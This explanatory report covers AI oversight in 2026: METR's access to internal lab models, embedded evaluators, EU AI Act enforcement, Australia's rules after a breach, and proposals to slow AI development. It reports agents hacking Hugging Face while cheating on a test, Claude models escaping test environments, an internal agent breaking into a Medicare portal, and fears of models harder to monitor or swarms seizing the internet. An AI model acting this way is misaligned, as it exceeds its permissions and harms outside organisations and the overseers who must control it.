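METR has tested models even earlier, while companies were using them internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also gave METR private information about how staff used and monitored AI. This kind of access is useful because a model can do serious damage inside or outside a company long before customers can buy it, and a pre-release test may come too late.

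### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

That danger became real in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the agents as trying to cheat on the test. No customer had asked for the attack, and OpenAI had not intended it.

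OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigate. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries reporting by Reuters, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They told OpenAI about gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the final visit.

The investigators' persistence clearly improved the investigation, but it also shows how much they depended on OpenAI. They could not seize OpenAI's records or search them freely, and they could ask about a missing transcript only if something made them notice that it was missing.

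OpenAI redacted private information from the report, which came out on 26 August. METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that they had considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting investigators after future incidents when they decided what to write and redact.

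Investigators are in an uncomfortable position because a harsh report might give the public a clearer warning but make the next company refuse them access. METR doesn't accept payment for this work, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still needs companies' permission to investigate and relies partly on computing access that they supply.

The investigation explained an attack after it happened. It contributed to the debate about slowing AI development, but could not undo the damage or require OpenAI to change its systems. METR is now investigating separate incidents in which Claude models escaped from test environments and entered the systems of outside organisations.

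### The embedded evaluators

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could watch training, question staff and trace a problem to the decision that caused it. Amodei said they should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI promised editorial independence.

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Three days later, Anthropic had apparently softened its position in talks with some evaluators. It now says that evaluators it has worked with before can choose their methods, conclusions and what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI says it doesn't want the right to approve a report's full text, but will redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether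 the redactions were major.

Companies have good reason to worry about leaks, because someone who understands one lab's training methods could be very useful to another lab. The measures under discussion include having employees watch evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The second measure would make it harder to compare companies, and being able to compare them was one of the strengths of METR's four-company pilot.

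Tom's Guide also raises a conflict of interest. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work, and Anthropic will pay for it directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess, and this arrangement doesn't seem to meet that condition. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, which would be a better test of the idea.

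So far, the companies have kept the promise only in part. Mowshowitz's complaint that evaluators have not received full employee-like access is consistent with the negotiations Reuters describes. Independent evaluation is also one of the four measures in the White House accord that AI executives signed in September, but the accord doesn't specify how the evaluations should work.

### METR's finding about Anthropic's pace

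METR did its most revealing work inside a lab under a separate arrangement with Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave it access to information about training and computing power and to results from unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up the development of more capable AI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's AI R&D was accelerating. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The article also reports a speedup of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own benchmark index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

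METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. If Anthropic is making two years' worth of progress in one, AI would account for roughly 0.8 of the extra year, and without it the company would be moving roughly 1.2 times as fast as before. METR gave little weight to employees' guesses that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. It also warned that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

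An outsider using the public interface could not have reached METR's result. METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 times acceleration given in the system card for one of Anthropic's released models, because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Internal access also let METR check the company's public statements. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration overall.

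Readers still have to trust METR to a large extent, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would harm the company commercially and show other developers how to go faster.

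The second reason is plausible on safety grounds, since openness can spread dangerous methods as easily as safe ones. But outsiders can't easily tell which redactions it justifies, because the same details would also help Anthropic's competitors. A government body with the right to see the unredacted evidence could check METR's conclusions without making those details public.

### From finding a fault to stopping a release

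In the example with one dangerous system, a safety technique reduced the risk from 10% to 6%. Suppose the builder applies that technique only after a tester finds a fault. If *d* is the chance that the tester finds the fault and *f* the chance that the builder then fixes it before release, testing cuts the expected risk by 4 × *d* × *f* percentage points.

Authority to hold back a model can matter more than better access to it. If the tester has a 60% chance of finding the fault and the builder has a 50% chance of fixing it, both invented figures, the cut is 1.2 points. Better access that raised the chance of finding the fault to 90% would increase the cut to 1.8 points. If someone could instead hold back the model until the builder fixed every fault the tester found, the cut would be 2.4 points even without better access.

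Companies seem most willing to make fixes that are quick and clear. In 2025 America's CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computers it was using, and OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. Engineers can patch such a flaw and check that the attack no longer works. They have no comparable repair for a model that sometimes deceives its users, and retraining it could delay a valuable product.

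Getting a company to act on a finding about its overall level of risk is harder still. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Much of the evidence came from a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the next report and was more reassuring. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

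Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, went further after reading the November assessment. She thought Anthropic had already crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Neither she nor METR could make that judgement binding, because Anthropic wrote the threshold, decides when a model has crossed it, and chooses what to do next.

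Anthropic announced its six-week training delay 25 days after METR published its findings, so the findings could have had some influence on the decision. However, Amodei has said that no particular risk prompted the delay.

Mowshowitz points out that the major labs already use third-party tests, and that a test can be ineffective even when everyone takes it. According to WSOC-TV, the legislation Amodei has proposed would require embedded evaluators and block models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities.

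## Laws for models built abroad

The law Amodei has proposed would bind most of the leading labs because they are American. Most other countries have no frontier developer to regulate, but they can set conditions for selling AI to their people. The European Union does this through its AI Act, which covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company built it. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task.

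The EU's power comes from its market of about 450 million people. It can't stop a company from building a dangerous system in California, but it can fine the company and keep the model off the European market. If companies take that threat seriously, the law could make them adopt safety practices that they would never have copied from a rival.

### What the AI Act requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model has had some basic duties since August 2025. Arab 48 lists them as keeping technical documentation, informing companies that build the model into their products, having a copyright policy, and publishing a summary of the training data.

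The Act adds further duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. The provider of such a model must:

- test it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm
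- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattacks.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists dangers that providers must address, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control is an important addition because few of the company frameworks METR compared explicitly covered it.

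The EU has weakened or delayed other parts of the Act. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), amendments in July 2026 postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, until at least December 2027. The duties for general-purpose models remained in force.

### The Code of Practice

The Act says little about how to carry out these duties, so the EU had 13 independent experts write a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are not. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and a chapter on safety and security for those with systemic risk. A company that follows the safety chapter has to:

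1. write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules
2. examine each new model for the main systemic risks, and judge the results against criteria that it set in advance
3. add safeguards, and hold the model back if the remaining risk is unacceptable
4. have independent outsiders test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified testers
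5. send the AI Office a report that justifies releasing the model
6. report serious incidents within two to 15 days of learning about them, depending on the harm. The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

Most of this resembles the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. The main difference is that a regulator reads the documents and can ask questions. Like those frameworks, the Code has the weakness that each company largely sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

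The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral among the companies that signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the other chapters for "overreach". Meta refused to sign, calling the Code too restrictive. TechInformed found no Chinese company among the first signatories.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, show by other means that it does. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. xAI received one of the lowest safety grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, yet its choice suggests that it was more willing to accept the EU's safety rules than its copyright rules.

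The Code could give alignment research a new way to reach other developers. The Commission describes the safety chapter as a set of state-of-the-art practices. If one lab shows that a better safeguard is practical, the AI Office can ask other companies why they don't use it or something equally good. A trailing lab could then influence the leader without winning its trust. The AI Office has not publicly used the Code this way yet, and a vague standard would give companies plenty of room to argue.

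### Is there a Brussels effect?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for foreign companies' tendency to follow EU rules everywhere. They do so when selling one product worldwide is cheaper than making a separate version for Europe. When the EU made USB-C the standard charging port for phones, for example, Apple switched its new iPhones to it worldwide.

AI models only partly fit this pattern. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to train a separate one for Europe. If EU rules led it to filter knowledge about weapons out of the pretraining data, customers everywhere would get the filtered model. Developers can much more easily limit paperwork, incident reports, output filters and release dates to one region. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for safety techniques applied during training, but the Code's measures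 are mostly tests, plans and reports.

There is no clear example so far of a developer changing how it trains or tests models worldwide because of the Code. xAI comes closest. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported its decision on 31 July 2025, and xAI published the final version of its safety framework the following month. But it had released a draft in February, after other governments pressed for one at the Seoul summit, so the EU was at most partly responsible for the framework.

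METR's count of published frameworks didn't rise between March and December 2025, although the Code appeared and the Act's first duties for these models took effect in that time. This is weak evidence against a Brussels effect, because the Code doesn't always require a company to publish its framework, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause is stronger evidence, because Anthropic had already signed the whole Code and still loosened its policy worldwide.

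The European market seems valuable enough to keep companies there. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a 2023 report that OpenAI might leave the EU if its rules were too strict. OpenAI stayed and later signed the Code. This suggests it preferred complying to losing European customers, though the final rules may also have been easier to follow than it had feared.

### The Commission's new powers

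Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes its main powers, and only one of them has been in use so far:

| Power | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information | Several rounds of requests |
| Evaluate a model itself | None announced |
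| Require a company to reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The percentage limit on fines applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, the point at which the two limits are equal. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than California's law allows for a single violation.

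Losing access to the European market could cost even more. If Europe provided a fifth of that company's revenue (an invented figure), six months without European sales would cost it €2 billion. But a ban would also hurt European businesses that had come to depend on the model, which makes the threat less believable. The Commission will probably reserve bans for emergencies.

### What the Commission has done so far

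The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler may have more direct knowledge of the requests, because his firm represents providers in their dealings with the EU.

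Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests, but the Commission didn't name the recipients, so it is unclear whether any Chinese developer had to answer questions about safety.

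OpenAI and Anthropic received safety requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The summer's hacking incidents had made the matter urgent. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the companies to get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

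On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more detailed questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it wanted to know:

- how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices
- what they knew about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

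The Commission received OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Bloomberg also reported that in October the Commission had asked the companies about the incidents. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

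This is fairly quick for a regulator that had held its powers for only four months, but slow compared with AI development. At least five months will have passed between the Hugging Face attack and the start of any formal case, enough time for the lead among AI developers to change about three times at the recent rate.

### Models inside the lab and outside Europe

The Act has a large gap for models a company uses only internally. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this covers the summer's incidents, which happened during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagreed. The official said the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

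The Commission could also cite the Act's duties for models with systemic risk, which include reducing the risks from their development, according to KultureGeek. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This reading seems plausible for a model that the company later sells, but a court may have to decide.

Even if the Commission wins, it could act only after something had gone wrong. A lab could use an unreleased model to automate its AI research, the activity that most worries Hubinger and others, and the EU would have no clear right to intervene until the model affected Europe. California's law goes further by requiring regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use.

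A developer could also release a model elsewhere and withhold it from Europe. It would lose some revenue, but the EU would lose most of its power over that model. Europeans could still be harmed if the model attacked computers across borders. The Commission's claim that the Act covers effects on the EU market partly addresses this, but the Commission can hardly withdraw a model that was never sold there. Uuk reports that the EU is also pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Such rules would address the problem more directly if the United States agreed to them.

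Washington is more likely to resist for now. Bloomberg notes that Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Abiri argues that governments that see AI as a race are tempted to drop safety rules for a lead that competitors erase within months. If European leaders gave in to pressure from Washington, the AI Office could keep all its legal powers and still hesitate to use them.

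### Open weights

An open licence doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk from the Act's main safety duties. Arab 48 explains that the exemptions for open-source models cover some of the paperwork and don't apply to these models. Chinese developers that offer powerful open-weight models in Europe therefore have to test them and reduce their risks, just as OpenAI does.

The Act is harder to enforce once a model's weights are public. If the Commission ordered a recall, the developer and hosting companies in Europe could remove their own copies, but not those that people had already downloaded. A fine is also harder to collect from a developer with few European customers and no European office. The Act can do the most good before the weights are public, by making developers test a model while they can still change it.

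### Checking what companies report

Much of the system relies on companies describing their own models accurately. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but that the reports gave no overall picture. The Commission had learned about some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

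A company can only report incidents it has noticed, but a duty to report can give it a reason to search its records for others, especially if the penalty for failing to look is larger than the embarrassment of finding something. A company can also be fined for a misleading answer to a formal request, so leaving out bad news is riskier there than in a voluntary report.

Supporters of the Act want the EU to do more of the checking itself. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission is already building secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Mätzler reports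 that the AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could reveal problems that a company's answers leave out.

Testing frontier models takes people who understand how developers train and monitor them, and the labs compete for the same few specialists. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and can consult a panel of 60 outside experts. The panel should help with difficult judgements, but part-time advisers can't replace staff who examine models every day. Britain's AISI has more experience of this work than the EU, but it depends on developers giving it access voluntarily, while the EU has strong legal rights.

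### The Medicare breach in Australia

Australia had no law like the EU's and no testing record like Britain's when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending.

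| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent hacks into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach after a review of past agent activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
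| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |

The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after OpenAI's email. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. But the agent had got in without a password, and the government did not know until OpenAI told it.

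The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI had apparently not recorded the incident for the first 54 days, and it then waited another 29. If the EU Code's five-day limit had applied, it would have required a report by 17 August, more than three weeks before the email. Even a strict deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, and the Code's limit might not have covered this breach, given the dispute over internal models.

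### What Australia could compel

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that Australian law did not require them to report such breaches. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that both said they would welcome a legal duty to do so. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said society's representatives should make more of these decisions so that the company wasn't making all of them. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

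The government was considering whether the agent's actions had broken existing laws, but it had no AI law that let it demand the company's records, examine the model or order changes to its training. Kwon travelled from the United States to testify. A separate Senate inquiry asked Altman and Amodei in writing to appear, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, but an Australian committee has little power over an executive who lives in California.

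Australia has a smaller market than the EU, but AI companies also want its land and electricity. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to be the main customers of large data centres planned there, which still need approval. The parliamentary committee tried to use this leverage in a letter to the prime minister on 12 October. It recommended that companies give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, as Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports. It also wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies.

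Early access would give the government some control before a model is released, which the EU largely lacks. But it would work only for companies that train models in Australia, and a developer that disliked the condition could train elsewhere.

### Australia's planned rules

On 10 November the Australian government announced mandatory safety and security standards for frontier AI companies operating in the country. The companies would have to accept independent evaluations and report incidents promptly, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. According to 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*, the government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach, and the Medicare portal will stay closed.

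The review also suggested considering a new criminal offence. UA.News, relaying a Guardian report, says the offence could apply to a company whose model causes harm, if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This would go further than a reporting rule, because the company's liability would depend on how carefully it had built the model. A developer might then have a strong reason to adopt another lab's proven safety technique, since ignoring it could look unreasonable in court.

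The parliamentary committee published its final report in late November, with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that the committee wants labs to accept embedded evaluators, and suggests that labs training models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. A British or American institute could then examine a model once on behalf of several countries. That would save the time of scarce specialists, but Australia would depend on the other institute's access to the model and its willingness to share its findings.

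The committee also proposed that regulators not use certain mandatory incident reports to impose penalties, though they could still investigate independently. This protection would make it less risky for a company to admit a breach quickly, and would probably produce more useful reports than punishing every disclosure.

None of this is law yet. The government expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Until it passes, OpenAI and Anthropic can decide for themselves whether to tell Australia about another breach like the one in June.

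## Proposals to slow down together, and what race models predict

Laws like the one Australia plans take time to pass, and developers may train several models in the meantime. A safety technique protects people from a dangerous system only if it is ready before the system is. A lab that wants more time for alignment research therefore has to worry about its rivals' schedules as well as its own.

Suppose an alignment technique needs 18 more months of work, while the leading lab will build a dangerous system in 12 months and a second lab in 15. If only the leader waits six months, the second lab will still finish three months before the technique is ready. The technique will be ready in time only if both labs wait, so a careful lab has a reason to seek a joint slowdown.

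### From an open letter to two company statements

In June 2026, Anthropic raised the idea of a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company cited agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. It thought a pause would hold only if the leading labs joined and could credibly show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, told the magazine he didn't think the call was genuine.

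The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the letter, as the economists Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need.

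Amodei used the same phrase in September, when he called for an actual slowdown. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that such a swarm could take over the internet within 6–12 months, using a persistent network of hijacked computers.

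The first step in his plan was embedded evaluators. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it. He believed an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

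Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. The governments of the two leading AI countries were much less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". He also quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which saw the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the country out of global governance.

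Both companies returned to the subject on 30 November. Amodei published his second essay, which proposed federal laws and described what Anthropic was doing on its own. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement a few hours later, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic mostly wants to control how quickly one model can help build the next, while OpenAI wants to limit how capable models become before monitoring improves.

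### Anthropic's delay and waiting periods

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants to use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and that more than 100 others are moving. The company now trains and runs its most sensitive models on computing clusters with tightly restricted access.

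Small-scale research continues during the delay, so Anthropic will probably recover some of the lost time. The most concrete result so far is in security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that staff found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in Anthropic's internal systems. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

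Its second measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Researchers can still use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants federal law to impose a wait of 60–90 days on every frontier company and to let a qualified agency extend it. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

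The effect depends on how much a new model speeds up research. Suppose developing the next model would take 180 days with the old model's help. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast and the lab must wait *w* days before using it, the work takes

w + (180 − w) / k

days. With invented speedups of two and ten, the results are:

| Wait | New model doubles research speed | New model makes research ten times as fast |
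|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

Anthropic's 14-day wait adds only a week if the new model doubles the speed of research, which is about the acceleration METR found at the company. Longer waits become important if AI makes research much faster. A 90-day wait would limit a lab to about four generations of models a year, however fast the new model was, while a 14-day wait would allow up to 26. So the legal version could prevent runaway acceleration without slowing today's research much.

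The exemption for safety work may be a loophole. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research and can make models more capable. A lab could therefore prepare for the next model during the wait without technically breaking the rule. The proposed law would also apply only to models much more capable than their predecessors, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in smaller steps.

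Amodei's other proposals are closer to ordinary regulation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and again before release. Regulators could block any of these steps. Amodei would also stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety had improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on computing power. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he suggests no values for them.

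### A common measure from OpenAI

A threshold needs a measure that applies to every lab's models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers calculate it from a model's predictions of each token, a word or part of a word, in text it has not trained on. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

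log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

A lower score means better predictions. Pachocki gave scores for OpenAI's models on its internal code. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, they correspond to these typical probabilities (geometric means) for the correct token:

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
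| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| An unnamed newer model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Major new abilities he can't predict |

The differences look small, but they accompanied very large changes in what the models could do. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a burst of improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027 and doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it. One possible condition is a successor to monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. He didn't propose a number or a date for the limit.

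Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure of danger, and Pachocki acknowledges several of them. It covers only pretraining, so it misses the large gains that come from teaching a model to reason. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years would have counted as harmless under a limit based on perplexity alone. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score either, and a tiny improvement near it could mean a big jump in ability.

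Scores from different labs are also hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently and use different test data. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and dividing the text the same way. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol base model. Labs that make different choices could instead report the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers objected that a model with a low score isn't necessarily accurate.

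Even so, the disclosure is valuable because it gives outsiders and rivals a regular measure of progress inside a lab. It also captures progress from better algorithms, which limits on computing power miss because the same chips can produce a more capable model. But Anthropic had not published comparable scores by early December. thezvi thinks securities law may be one reason, because the company was in the quiet period after its stock market launch until 14 December. Anthropic prefers tests of capabilities but has not named a specific alternative.

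Altman and Brockman made perplexity part of a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how much smarter than people AI can become, because people might not be able to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. They would raise the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor its models.

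This addresses part of Amodei's problem, since he wants thresholds but hasn't said how to measure them. Amodei in turn proposes the legal enforcement that OpenAI's statement leaves out. Altman calls the limit a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A limit "relative to people" would be particularly hard to apply, because AI systems are already far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

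### Objections to the proposals

One difficulty is checking that a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. But the blog also found better evidence than Amodei's essay. Anthropic's stock market filing of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Because the filing came before METR's November report on the company's pace, the report can't have prompted the original decision, though Anthropic may have learned of the findings while METR was working there.

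A slowdown can also help rivals that don't join it. Google has released four Gemini 4 frontier models since mid-October, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay when the leading American companies are so close together. OpenAI also says its own pause in September hurt it competitively. Altman and Brockman say they often make such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

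Other critics fear that the rules would protect the companies proposing them. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a video startup, who argues that incumbents will get to write any rules made for labs that can afford large legal teams. He also thinks Amodei says too little about who would control the regulator. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which answers part of the first concern. But a startup that reached the frontier would face thresholds its largest competitors had helped design, and it might struggle to afford the required safeguards.

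China is probably the hardest problem. Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. In the example where a new model doubles research speed, a 90-day wait sets American labs back 45 days per generation, so a six-month lead would disappear after about four generations if Chinese developers kept their pace. But they might slow down too, because they learn partly from American models and publications. Amodei would combine pacing with tighter controls on chips and on Chinese access to data centres abroad. This could protect the American lead, but it also makes the plan look more like what the Global Times accused it of being.

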